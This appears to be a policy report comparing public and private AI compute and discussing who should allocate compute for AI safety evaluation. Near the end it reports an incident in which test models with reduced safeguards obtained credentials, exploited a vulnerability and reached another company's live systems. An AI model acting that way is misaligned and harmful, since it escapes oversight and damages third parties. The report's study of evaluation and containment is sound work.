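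Supporters of the partnership reply that it costs taxpayers less and started sooner. The pilot opened nine months before October 2024, the deadline NAIRR would have had to start operating if Congress had funded the task force's plan on the day it came out. But NSF could start early mainly because the public had already paid for supercomputers. The six systems that CSET counted all belonged to national laboratories or university computing centres.

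The savings are modest compared with the original plan. Voltage Park's gift is worth about $3.3 million, while the task force wanted $2.25 billion for resources. Donors can also stop giving, as the three paused clouds show. The hardest company contributions to replace are NAIRR's credits for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, because no public computer can run those models. The government could buy the credits instead of accepting them as gifts. The companies would still control the models but would have no claim to a say in which researchers got the credits.

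## How does the United Kingdom reserve compute for AI safety?

The UK government has promised AISI dedicated time on public AI supercomputers, but CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, has no such promise. The supercomputers belong to AIRR, which is free for the researchers, small companies and public bodies it accepts.

AIRR's largest machine is Isambard-AI, which cost £225 million, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. It has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each combining an H100-type GPU with a conventional processor. AIRR's other machine, Zenith, is at Cambridge and replaced Dawn in October 2026.

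### A track of its own

The promise to AISI comes from DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), a plan by what was then the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The department thought that Britain had been too slow in handing out public compute and too concerned with keeping the machines busy. It now prefers "big bets over small wins", and divides AIRR's capacity into three kinds of access:

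- General use is for short projects by academics, companies and public bodies, with a simple application.
- Mission-driven science gets longer allocations, through calls on subjects such as nuclear fusion, new materials and medical research.
- Two government bodies, AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit, have dedicated tracks. The Sovereign AI Unit backs British AI companies and has up to £500 million to do it.

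Action 5 of the Roadmap guarantees the dedicated tracks and lets each body allocate its own capacity. AISI can therefore start an experiment without competing against fusion researchers or asking an AI company for chips. Under the Roadmap, AISI is expected to use its capacity to evaluate models, attack them to find weaknesses, and analyse risks from the most advanced systems. DSIT justified this by saying that AISI has to work "independently, flexibly, and at scale".

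### How much compute does AISI get?

The Roadmap does not set a number of GPU-hours, a percentage, or a minimum for AISI. techUK, a technology trade association, said in July 2025 that the new allocation model needed more detail. The government still does not appear to have published how much computing time AISI has received or used.

The missing number matters a great deal. If every chip ran all year, Isambard-AI would supply

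5,448 chips × 8,760 hours = about 47.7 million GPU-hours

The table shows how much compute AISI would have under three possible shares. The last column gives the number of 20,000-hour pre-training runs each share would allow, the size that Tice and colleagues used in *Alignment Pretraining*.

| Share of Isambard-AI | GPU-hours a year | Value at $3.28 an hour | Pre-training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
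| 1% | 477,000 | $1.6 million | 24 |
| 5% | 2.4 million | $7.8 million | 119 |
| 10% | 4.8 million | $15.7 million | 239 |

A 1% share would be enough to test and fine-tune open-weight models and to pre-train a few small ones. A 10% share would let AISI run a research programme that few universities could match. AISI has recruited over 100 technical staff, so even a 5% share would provide fewer than three chips per person.

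AISI shares some of its compute with outside researchers. Geodesic Research, a philanthropically funded safety group, thanks AISI in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) for access to Isambard-AI, without which it could not have done the work. The group also used API credits from OpenAI and Anthropic to generate training text and grade answers. AISI can share compute because it controls its own allocation, but the total it shares can't be calculated from the acknowledgements in a few papers.

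### Open models on Isambard-AI, closed models elsewhere

AISI can use its reserved chips on any model whose weights it holds. Isambard-AI groups its chips in fours, and four groups would hold a model with a trillion parameters.

*Retrieval-augmented reasoning with lean language models* (2025) reports that training on six groups at once added overhead and reduced efficiency. But much useful work needs little compute. The same project used only about 80 GPU-hours to fine-tune its final 32-billion-parameter model. That would cost about $260 at the September price.

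Testing open-weight models is worth reserving compute for because nobody can withdraw the weights once they are public. AISI found that the recent open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI can use Isambard-AI to study abilities that anyone can now use without a company's safeguards, though it will often have seen them first in a closed model.

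To test closed models such as Claude or GPT-6.2 Astra, AISI needs tokens and the developer's permission rather than chips. AISI's research platform seems to run at least partly in the cloud, since its engineers described in July 2026 how they had used frontier models to search it for cloud misconfigurations. Isambard-AI could still help with parts of the work, for example by running an open-weight model that grades transcripts. But AISI could have tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy without using Isambard-AI, as long as OpenAI gave it access.

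### Safety researchers outside AISI

Everyone else applies to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research. Its largest offer in 2026 was AI Open Access, with 50,000 to 1,400,000 GPU-hours per project on Isambard-AI over six or twelve months. That is worth $164,000 to $4.6 million at the September price.

UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* lists six priority areas: AI for scientific discovery, engineering biology, fusion energy, materials science, medical research and quantum technology. AI safety is not one of them. A safety group could apply under AI for scientific discovery, which includes new algorithms and software tools, but reviewers would score its proposal partly on how well it fits the priorities.

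Applicants review one another's proposals. Each receives up to five, from a pool arranged so that reviewers cannot improve their own ranking by marking a rival down. UKRI then sorts the proposals into three tiers and may draw lots within the top two. Using applicants as reviewers saves UKRI from having to find hundreds of outside experts. But most of the priority areas are in the natural sciences and engineering, so a proposal on a topic such as deceptive models may well go to people who have never worked on it.

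UKRI and the department may pause a successful applicant's project to make room for "high priority projects and urgent national requirements". The call had a single deadline, 17 July, according to ELIXIR-UK's *Access compute resource for AI x engineering biology research*.

The Gateway route is easier to use but much smaller, with up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months. The example topics in UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* include algorithms that resist attacks and explain their decisions, so much safety research would fit. A staff member does a quick review, and successful applicants can expect to start about a month after applying. UKRI prioritises first-time users and again draws lots if it has too few hours. A project that has used over 90% of its time can ask for another 50%.

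| Route | GPU-hours | Who chooses the projects | Place of safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's track | Not published | AISI | Its main purpose |
| Sovereign AI | Up to 1 million per startup | Sovereign AI | Incidental |
| AI Open Access | 50,000–1,400,000 | UKRI and the department, after review by other applicants | Not a listed priority |
| Gateway | Up to 10,000 | UKRI and the department, after a staff review | Several suitable topics |

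There is also a Rapid Access route with up to 20,000 hours, but it is only for small and medium-sized organisations, according to Isambard-AI's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*.

A Gateway award provides enough compute to run the 24-run fine-tuning experiment described earlier eight times, but not enough for one of Tice and colleagues' pre-training runs, even with the extra 50%. A project the size of Gemma Scope, at about 44,000 H100-hours, is far too large for Gateway and slightly too small for the open call. Outside researchers can therefore get public compute for fine-tuning fairly easily, but for anything much bigger they have to fit the science priorities, persuade AISI or find a donor.

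### The Alignment Project and Nvidia's gift

AISI also leads the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers working to make AI systems behave as intended. It began in July 2025 with over £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Amazon offered up to £5 million in cloud credits on top of the grants.

The first round ended up larger. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* puts it at over £27 million for more than 60 projects. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged roughly £450,000. OpenAI and Microsoft have joined the funders since the launch, alongside Anthropic, Amazon, and several governments and charities.

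Amazon's £5 million is about $6.7 million, which would buy roughly 2 million H100-hours if Amazon charged the September price. An equal split among 60 projects would give each about 34,000 hours, more than three times a Gateway award. The fund supports fields as different as computer science and cognitive science, so some projects need hardly any compute and the others could have more than an equal share.

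The credits avoid the biggest problem with UKRI's open call, because the whole fund is for safety research. But researchers can't rely on the fund for future work, because applications have closed and AISI says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. It does expect to offer other academic grants.

OpenAI and Anthropic help to fund research on the dangers of their own products, which is a conflict of interest. The conflict is milder than for an evaluator who depends on the company it tests, because there are many funders, AISI runs the programme, and the grants support research on methods rather than verdicts on a particular model. It would be more serious if a grantee found that a funder's main safety method didn't work.

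A much larger gift followed in October 2026, when Nvidia promised $250 million of compute over five years for research on the safety and security of AI agents. The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026) reports that the compute will go to leading academic laboratories at $50 million a year. Carrillo's *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (2026) reports that the laboratories will access it through British cloud companies that work with Nvidia, and that Imperial College London is among the beneficiaries.

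At the September price, $50 million would buy about 15 million H100-hours a year, nearly a third of what Isambard-AI can supply. The number of hours will be smaller if Nvidia values its gift at higher prices or provides newer chips. Even half as many hours would be a large increase for university safety groups, which could then attempt pre-training studies that most of them cannot run now. However, Nvidia sells chips to the companies whose agents these groups will study, so it has a stake in what the groups find.

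### Startups want more hours than the machine has

The Sovereign AI Unit offers each startup it supports up to 1 million GPU-hours. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports that the unit received over 200 applications for more than 67 million GPU-hours in three months. Isambard-AI would need about 17 months to supply that much, even if it ran without interruption and had no other users.

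The startups will get less compute than these requests suggest, and may need less too. The compute is free, so applicants have little reason to ask for less, and many applications will fail. The unit initially chose six startups to receive compute alone. If each received the full million hours, they would use about an eighth of Isambard-AI's yearly capacity. In June the unit doubled the compute available to its startups. Until AIRR grows by at least as much, the extra hours have to come from other users.

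*The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) describes an official evaluation by the consultancy London Economics. The AI Research Resource (AIRR) had enough capacity in its first phase, when 43 universities ran 414 projects, but demand has begun to reach the limits of that capacity, largely because of Sovereign AI.

Estimates of national demand are harder to use. Salmon also reports that another consultancy, Technopolis, estimates that Britain currently needs 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year and that national programmes meet about 15% of this demand. Fifteen per cent would be at least 5 billion hours, over a hundred times what Isambard-AI can supply. Either the 15% measures something other than GPU-hours, perhaps the share of users, or the total is far too high. The startups' applications are a better guide to the shortage because they are requests for time on these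 machines.

DSIT's *AIRR Heterogeneous Supercomputer Host Site Selection* (2026) describes a £750 million supercomputer whose first part should open in early 2028, with full service in the 2029–30 financial year. The government is also adding a cloud service, which could provide more compute sooner. DSIT will decide who may use the new supercomputer and could extend AISI's track to it, but the site selection plan does not commit the department to doing so.

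Safety research also has to compete with economic growth for public compute. A companion report to the evaluation estimates that public spending on AI compute returns about £6 for every £1. An estimate like that would include the value of a new drug company, but a cyberattack that AISI helped to prevent would be very hard to count. Because AISI's share of compute is unpublished, ministers could move hours from AISI to startups without anyone outside government noticing. Publishing each track's yearly total would make such a change visible without revealing what AISI was testing.

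### A guarantee of chips but not of models

The UK government reserved compute for AISI through a policy paper and a ministerial statement to Parliament, not through a law. Ministers also set up AISI itself without legislation and changed its mandate twice in 15 months, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out. A later government could therefore drop the reserved track without passing a law.

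AISI's access to closed models is even less secure. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI cannot compel companies to share their models and depends on their goodwill. AISI has described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "ongoing voluntary collaborations". If a company refuses to let AISI test a model before release, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public.

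The US government can also block AISI's access to American models. President Trump had barred American companies from testing their models at AISI and lifted the ban in October 2026, according to Meese (2026), in *Nvidia donerer regnekraft til KI-forskning i Storbritannia*. This claim deserves some caution because it is a brief remark in a Norwegian trade magazine. If it is right, AISI could test GPT-6.2 Astra before its November release only because Trump had lifted the ban a few weeks earlier.

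The 18-day shutdown of Fable 5 in June is better documented, and even full use of Isambard-AI would not have given AISI access to the model during that time. Parliament could require companies that sell AI models in Britain to let AISI test them first, but British law could not override an American export ban.

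## How does public computing capacity compare with what companies hold?

Isambard-AI has 5,448 chips. OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, enough to do a year of Isambard-AI's work in just over a day. A government would need to close much of that gap to train its own frontier model, but it needs far less computing power to test other people's models.

### Counting in H100s

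Data centres use many kinds of chip, so a comparison needs a common unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts them to H100-equivalents:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit speed ÷ an H100's peak 8-bit speed)

Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100s. Each GH200 in Isambard-AI counts as one H100. Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory, has 63,744 Intel chips that count as about 0.85 each. Frontier, at Oak Ridge, has about 37,600 older AMD chips that count as 0.19 each. Academics in any field can apply for time on Aurora and Frontier.

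| System | H100-equivalents | Multiple of Isambard-AI |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR's five federally supported systems, together | 1,360 | 0.25 |
| Isambard-AI (UK) | 5,448 | 1 |
| Frontier (US) | about 7,300 | 1.3 |
| JUPITER (Germany) | about 24,000 | 4.4 |
| Aurora (US) | about 54,000 | 10 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 769,000 | 141 |
| Meta Prometheus | 770,000 | 141 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 818,000 | 150 |
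| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 1,019,000 | 187 |
| SpaceXAI Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 271 |

Epoch AI estimates the company figures from satellite images, permits and knowledge of how data centres are built. The JUPITER figure comes from *Tender Specifications* (2026), published by EuroHPC JU, the body that runs Europe's shared supercomputers.

Peak speed is only a rough guide to useful work. Aurora has seven times Frontier's capacity by this method, yet the two machines score almost the same on a standard benchmark that uses low-precision arithmetic. Public rankings are also misleading. ITPro's *Inside Isambard-AI* reports that the machine ranked 11th in the world when it opened, but most AI companies don't submit their data centres to that ranking.

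The United States may soon have a much larger public machine, Solstice, which the Department of Energy announced in October 2025. It would give Argonne 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Judging by Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026), each Blackwell chip at Abilene is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so Solstice would have the equivalent of roughly 250,000 H100s, a quarter of Abilene's capacity. Safety researchers would have to share it with the rest of American science.

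### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very few chips and rent nearly all the compute they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates use separately, for December 2025:

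| Developer | H100-equivalents used | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because neither parent company discloses how much of its compute goes to its AI lab. OpenAI's total, which grew about 17-fold in two years, is better known because the company has published its power use. These figures are a year old, and the Abilene data center alone has since grown by about 770,000 H100-equivalents.

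Frontier AI developers use less than half of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million. A public evaluator that wants a thousand chips can rent them from a cloud company without asking a frontier developer, although several of the largest cloud companies invest in those developers.

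### A billion pounds against $828 billion

Five companies expect to spend up to $828 billion on capital investments in 2026, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*. Amazon plans $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion and SpaceX up to $88 billion. Some of this pays for warehouses and rockets, but most of the recent growth is for AI. Fitzgerald (2026) finds in *Follow the CAPEX* that the first four spent over $210 billion between July and September, 84% more than a year earlier.

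The five companies spend $828 billion a year, or about $2.3 billion a day. The UK's plan to expand AIRR by 2030 has a budget of just over £1 billion, which equals about 14 hours of that spending. The $2.6 billion that the NAIRR task force wanted over six years equals a little more than a day of it.

The UK plan would raise AIRR from 21 to 420 "AI exaFLOPS", a unit of a quintillion calculations per second. Isambard-AI accounts for nearly all of the 21, so the target is roughly

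420 ÷ 21 × 5,448 = about 109,000 H100-equivalents

Dividing 420 exaFLOPS by an H100's usual 8-bit speed would give about twice as many H100-equivalents. The government seems to have based its unit on a faster mode in which chips skip some of the zeros in their data. If the plan succeeds, Britain's public researchers will have about as much computing capacity in 2030 as SpaceXAI's first Colossus data centre had in September 2024, which was about 100,000 H100-equivalents.

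A twentyfold increase in AIRR's capacity over five years means doubling about every 14 months. Epoch AI calculates that the capacity of the largest single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Five more years at that pace would multiply it by about 380. That is hard to believe, because the largest site would then hold about 28 times as much compute as all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. Planned sites are a safer basis for comparison. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028. When Isambard-AI opened, it had 1.8% of the capacity of the largest site at the time, and AIRR in 2030 would have 2.9% of Hyperion's. But if the largest site's capacity doubles even once between 2028 and 2030, the UK's capacity will be smaller relative to it than in 2025, despite the twentyfold expansion.

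### The European Union

The EU has 19 AI factories, which are centres attached to its public supercomputers that give free support to start-ups and small companies. Researchers can apply for time on the supercomputers through regular calls. The EU also plans up to seven "gigafactories", none of which exists yet. Each would have at least 75,000 H100-equivalents, and the larger ones 100,000 or more. Companies would build and run them, and governments would buy a share of the computing time.

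Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, puts the cost at about €30 billion, of which €20 billion should come from private investors. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* reports that only about €1 billion of EU money is firm, and that most of the rest depends on a budget for 2028 onwards that member states have not agreed. If all seven are built with 100,000 chips each, together they will have about two thirds of Abilene's present capacity.

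*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) lists researchers, public bodies and businesses as future users, with a focus on start-ups and smaller firms, but mentions no share of capacity for safety work. The European Commission has the power to evaluate frontier models under the AI Act, so it has a clear use for some of the computing time that governments will buy.

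### Canada and India

Canada announced a C$2 billion compute strategy in December 2024. Up to C$1 billion was for public supercomputers, up to C$700 million for data centres built with industry, and up to C$300 million to help smaller companies pay for compute. The 2025 budget then set out C$925.6 million for a large public AI system, mostly from money the government had already put aside. By late 2025, academics could use only roughly 1,500 H100s, spread across four national clusters at universities and free to Canadian researchers in all fields. None of the strategy's three funds reserves a share for safety, and Canada's AI safety institute has a separate budget of C$50 million over five years.

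India has moved faster by leaving ownership to private cloud firms. Under the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024, the government subsidises time on these firms' chips for start-ups, researchers, students and public bodies. The original target was 10,000 chips, and by late 2025 the scheme offered about 38,000 at an average of 65 rupees an hour, less than a dollar. The chips are of several types, and many are slower than an H100. The mission's "safe and trusted AI" component received about 205 million of the total 103.7 billion rupees, or 0.2%. Safety researchers can also apply for the subsidised chips, and that access is probably worth more to them than the component's budget.

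### Countries with almost no AI compute

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier models. They think few other states could keep up in training, because the cost of a frontier model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. They recommend that smaller states instead negotiate guaranteed access to foreign models, run open-weight models on their own territory and pool computers with their neighbours.

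Evaluation is more realistic for these countries than training. In March 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre put the cost of one full attempt at a simulated attack on a company network at about £65, so a hundred attempts would cost about £6,500. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, would fit on five eight-chip H100 servers if each parameter took one byte. Together, those servers rent for about $22,000 a week. A small country's cyber agency could pay for either, though it might struggle to find people who can build good tests.

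A government can also use other governments' results. Woodward and Rogoyski report that AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot planned to release the full weights. The model completed The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step cyber range, in one of ten attempts. That result is as useful to Ghana or Uruguay as it is to Britain. But Ghana and Uruguay have no say in which models AISI tests, and neither institute is likely to check how a model behaves in Twi, a language spoken in Ghana.

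### What would a serious public evaluator need?

The gap matters most for training. In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that the largest training run could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents within two years. All seven gigafactories together would fall far short of that, as would every public system in the table.

An evaluator's needs can be estimated from the costs of individual tests and experiments. Suppose that a well-funded public body does the following in a year:

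| Work | Assumptions | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Testing closed models | 12 models, five areas of risk, with and without safeguards; 1,000 attempts per test at up to 50 million tokens each, costing $54,200 with discounts for repeated text | 2.0 million |
| Testing open-weight models | Four copies of a model the size of Kimi K3, on 160 H100s all year | 1.4 million |
| Retraining open-weight models to bring out hidden abilities | Six models of that size, on 560 H100s for two weeks each | 1.1 million |
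| Safety research | 20 pre-training runs of 20,000 hours, and 100 fine-tuning experiments of 1,152 hours | 0.5 million |
| Failed runs, debugging and idle time | As much again | 5.0 million |
| **Total** | | **10 million** |

The first row converts dollars to hours at $3.28 per hour, treating the whole price of a token as spending on chips. This probably overstates the compute, because the price also covers the developer's other costs and any profit. The figure of 560 H100s in the third row is based on 16 bytes of memory per parameter.

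Ten million H100-hours would cost about $33 million and keep about 1,140 H100s busy all year. Abilene's yearly capacity is

1,019,000 × 8,760 hours = 8.9 billion H100-hours

so the evaluator would need about 0.11% of it, or just under ten hours of the whole site. It would need about a fifth of Isambard-AI.

The result depends most on how the evaluator tests closed models. Without any discount for repeated text, the total rises to 0.4% of Abilene. With a limit of 500 million tokens per attempt, which some tests may soon require, it rises to 0.5%. With both changes, the total is 3.5% and the bill is about $1 billion, more than any government has offered its evaluators. An evaluator whose 100 technical staff each used as much AI as the median OpenAI researcher, at $2,400 per working day, would need another 0.2%.

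Yearly averages also understate demand in the busiest weeks. If a developer gives the evaluator four days with a new model, the ten tests on it need about 1,700 H100s at once. The developer has to supply those chips if the model is closed, so the evaluator needs a promise of capacity as well as a budget. Public chips would suffice for the open-weight testing and research, which take up 60% of the total.

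A few tenths of a percent of one site's computing capacity is a small amount for a company or a rich government to provide. It would not be enough for the evaluator to repeat a frontier training run or study how dangerous abilities emerge during one, and no plausible public budget would pay for enough.

### Chips, power and time

Governments with enough money still have to obtain the chips, and Woodward and Rogoyski describe shortages of both GPUs and the memory they need. The European Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies for the gigafactories, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe’s computing capacity*. All three companies are American, so Europe's "sovereign" computers will depend on the US government, which cut off Fable 5 in June. The largest buyers face delays too. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft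 cut its planned spending by $5 billion because other companies were late delivering capacity.

Electricity limits large public systems but hardly affects an evaluator. Colossus 2 draws about 0.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent and New Carlisle about 1.3, before cooling and other overheads add 20% to 50%. At those rates, with overheads included, the UK's 2030 target would take roughly 110 to 210 megawatts, while the evaluator's 1,140 H100s would take one or two megawatts.

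Public machines also age while governments decide how to replace them. DSIT warned in July 2025 that most of Britain's public research computers would reach the end of their lives within 18 months, which is about now. Isambard-AI's chips, released in 2023, will be seven years old in 2030. DSIT promises regular replacement and funding over several years, but does not expect yearly spending on AIRR to pass £300 million until 2029. Later spending buys faster chips, but researchers have to wait for them.

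Public procurement is slower than private construction. EuroHPC JU opened the gigafactory tender in July 2026, expects to choose the winners in early 2027 and gives them 18 months to begin operating. In November it moved one of the two deadlines to February 2027 so that member states could finish their budget procedures, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). The Abilene site had no working chips in June 2025 and over a million H100-equivalents 16 months later, though construction had begun in 2024.

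The machines then need engineers to run them and help researchers use them, and AI companies compete to hire the same people. In India, the cloud firms supply the engineers along with the chips. An evaluator could do the same and rent the thousand or so H100s it needs within weeks. It would pay more in years when rental prices rise, as they did in 2026, and would have to trust the cloud company with its test questions and any model weights it holds.

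## Who should decide who gets compute for AI safety?

A public evaluator could rent a thousand chips within weeks, but someone would still have to choose which experiments to run, and the developers of closed models could refuse to allow many of them.

Suppose a researcher suspects that a new closed model is better at hacking than it appeared in tests, and that retraining it on a few thousand examples would reveal the ability. To find out, she needs the model's weights or a developer willing to retrain it for her. She also needs permission to use dangerous examples, and a computer that the retrained model can't escape from. Retraining every parameter of a trillion-parameter model would take about 200 H100s, which cost about $220,000 for two weeks at the September price. A research grant could cover that, but whether she gets the rest depends on who is in charge. It could be the AI companies,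 a government evaluator, a public research funder, an independent body that companies must supply by law, or a group of countries.

### Companies decide

Companies already decide who may study their closed models. Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger, defends a strategy that would keep the most careful companies in that position. According to *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alexander thinks a worldwide pause would be best but probably won't happen, and that much of the hope therefore lies in a fallback he calls Plan C.

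Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, describes Scott Alexander's plan in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). Companies that take the danger of AI seriously would race ahead of the others. When AI is about to become dangerously capable, they would pause, put all their effort into making one model safe, and release it just before their rivals catch up. Alexander is arguing about who should build AI, but his plan implies that the company that builds a model would also decide how much compute goes into studying it, and when.

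The best argument for company control is that company staff already have the weights, the chips and the security. They could start the retraining experiment the same day, at the company's expense, without sending a dangerous model to anyone, but an outsider has no right to request the experiment.

Necula (2026), in *The Missing Feedback Loop in AI Safety Research*, proposes that companies routinely test outside researchers' methods on their own models and report the results. Researchers would send in their training recipes, and the weights would stay with the company. But the company would still choose which recipes to run and could withhold embarrassing results. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, doubt that companies have the right incentives, especially where responsible decisions about access conflict with duties to shareholders. They want companies to publish criteria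 for granting and withdrawing access. A researcher who was refused access could then at least check whether the company had followed its own rules.

Plan C also leaves much of the safety work until late. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a critique by a pseudonymous author, expects Anthropic to have a lead of less than a month to use up. Chips would not be the problem. If Anthropic put all the compute it was using at the end of 2025 into safety for 30 days, it would have

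1.19 million H100s × 720 hours = about 857 million H100-hours

which is as much as Isambard-AI could supply in 18 years. But a month is very little time for experiments that build on one another, or for people to check the results. Gan's model also favours early safety work.

Buterin objects that any company can think of itself as the careful one. He compares Plan C with a more openly nationalistic case for racing ahead and finds that they are nearly the same in practice. Outsiders who have to trust a company's good intentions cannot tell a careful company from one that only believes it is careful.

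They can't study its newest models either. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D*, used METR's data to compare Anthropic's internal and public models from late February to late September 2026. The internal models scored about 5 points higher on average on AECI, a capability index. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would bar a company from using a model to build its successor until the public had had access to that model for at least 90 days. Outsiders could then query the same models as insiders, but criminals could too, and the retraining experiment would still need the developer's consent.

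### A government evaluator has its own compute

The main example of this approach is the share of compute that Britain reserves for AISI. Taxpayers fund it, and AISI's staff choose the projects. The researcher would have to work for AISI or persuade its staff to take up her idea.

Government testers often get better access to models than academics do. Woodward and Rogoyski report that when AISI and CAISI assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, they compared it with American closed models whose system-level safeguards were off. But a developer can still refuse to let government testers retrain a model. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that regulators could eventually decide whether a high-risk model may go on sale, using independent tests that might require access to the weights. Developers would then have much more to lose by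 refusing.

American politicians and companies have moved partway towards this. A draft Senate bill would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026). In the same month, OpenAI asked Congress to make independent assessment and pre-release testing mandatory (Stanciuc, 2026). Accepting tests before release is a much smaller step than handing over weights for retraining.

Security is a good reason to prefer a government facility. Woodward and Rogoyski describe an accident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Several of its most capable models were running with reduced safeguards in a test environment the company believed was isolated. The models obtained login credentials, found a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. A model retrained to be better at hacking could do more damage in the same situation. A government could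 run experiments on such a model using machines with no internet connection, supervised by staff with security clearance. Universities could learn to do this too, since Woodward and Rogoyski point out that any organisation can practise containment on its own infrastructure.

The main weakness of letting a government decide is that it wants economic growth and military strength as well as safety, and it can favour evaluations that serve those aims. A security ministry would probably be interested in the researcher's suspicion about hacking, but it might not be interested in a suspicion that a model flatters its users or helps officials monitor their critics. Ministers can also cut the evaluator's compute unless a law fixes its share, and a later parliament could repeal that law.

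### A public body allocates by peer review

The AI governance experts who gave evidence to the British government's *Future of compute review* wanted more compute for academics, including those working on safety. They argued that whoever has large-scale compute determines which interests and incentives shape AI. Academics with enough compute could scrutinise commercial research, and they have less reason than companies to care about the next product.

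When publicly funded programmes allocate compute by peer review, experts score the proposals, so researchers do not need the backing of a minister or a company. An unknown group can win computing time with a good application. However, established scientists may mark down an unusual idea, and most programmes accept only applicants from their own country.

Peer review is slow. NAIRR could take three months to approve the retraining experiment and up to three more weeks to set it up. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and its successor in November, so the researcher might get her chips after the model she was worried about had been replaced. Funders could avoid much of the delay by giving trusted groups a block of compute hours in advance and reviewing afterwards how they used it. This would be unfair to newcomers without a track record, but probably worth it for urgent tests if the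 funder kept some hours for everyone else.

The larger problem is that reviewers can award compute but not access to closed models. In *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review* (2023), Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues wrote that one reason to give academics compute is to let them examine frontier models, and that access to the models themselves might achieve this more directly. They recommended that AIRR offer API access as well as computing time. NAIRR does offer API credits, while AIRR's main grants are in GPU-hours.

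Ordinary API credits would not let researchers retrain a model on dangerous examples. Kembery and colleagues suggest that developers consider offering interfaces for retraining, because a company can switch off a service but can't recall leaked weights. A public funder could negotiate one such service for all its grantees, with the filters on training data disabled for approved projects, but it could not force the developer to agree.

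### The law makes companies pay

An independent body with a legal claim on companies' compute would have the power to decide who gets it. Gan notes that the economist Charles Jones ended a 2025 paper on how much to spend on reducing AI risk by asking whether a tax on GPUs should fund safety research. The argument for such a tax is that the companies creating the risk should pay to have it checked but should not choose who checks it.

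Even a small levy would raise a lot. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Taking 0.1% of that for a year would give

6,130 chips × 8,760 hours = about 54 million H100-hours

worth about $176 million. That is more than the whole of Isambard-AI, and over five times what the public evaluator in the earlier estimate would need.

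The body could collect money or computing time. With money, it could rent chips from a cloud provider, so the tested company would never see the experiments. American drug companies have paid fees towards the Food and Drug Administration's reviews since 1992, and no company can withhold its fee because it dislikes a decision. But money alone would not give researchers access to closed models, so the law would have to make developers run approved experiments on their own machines. Developers would then see the experiments, but could no longer stop them without breaking the law or persuading a court.

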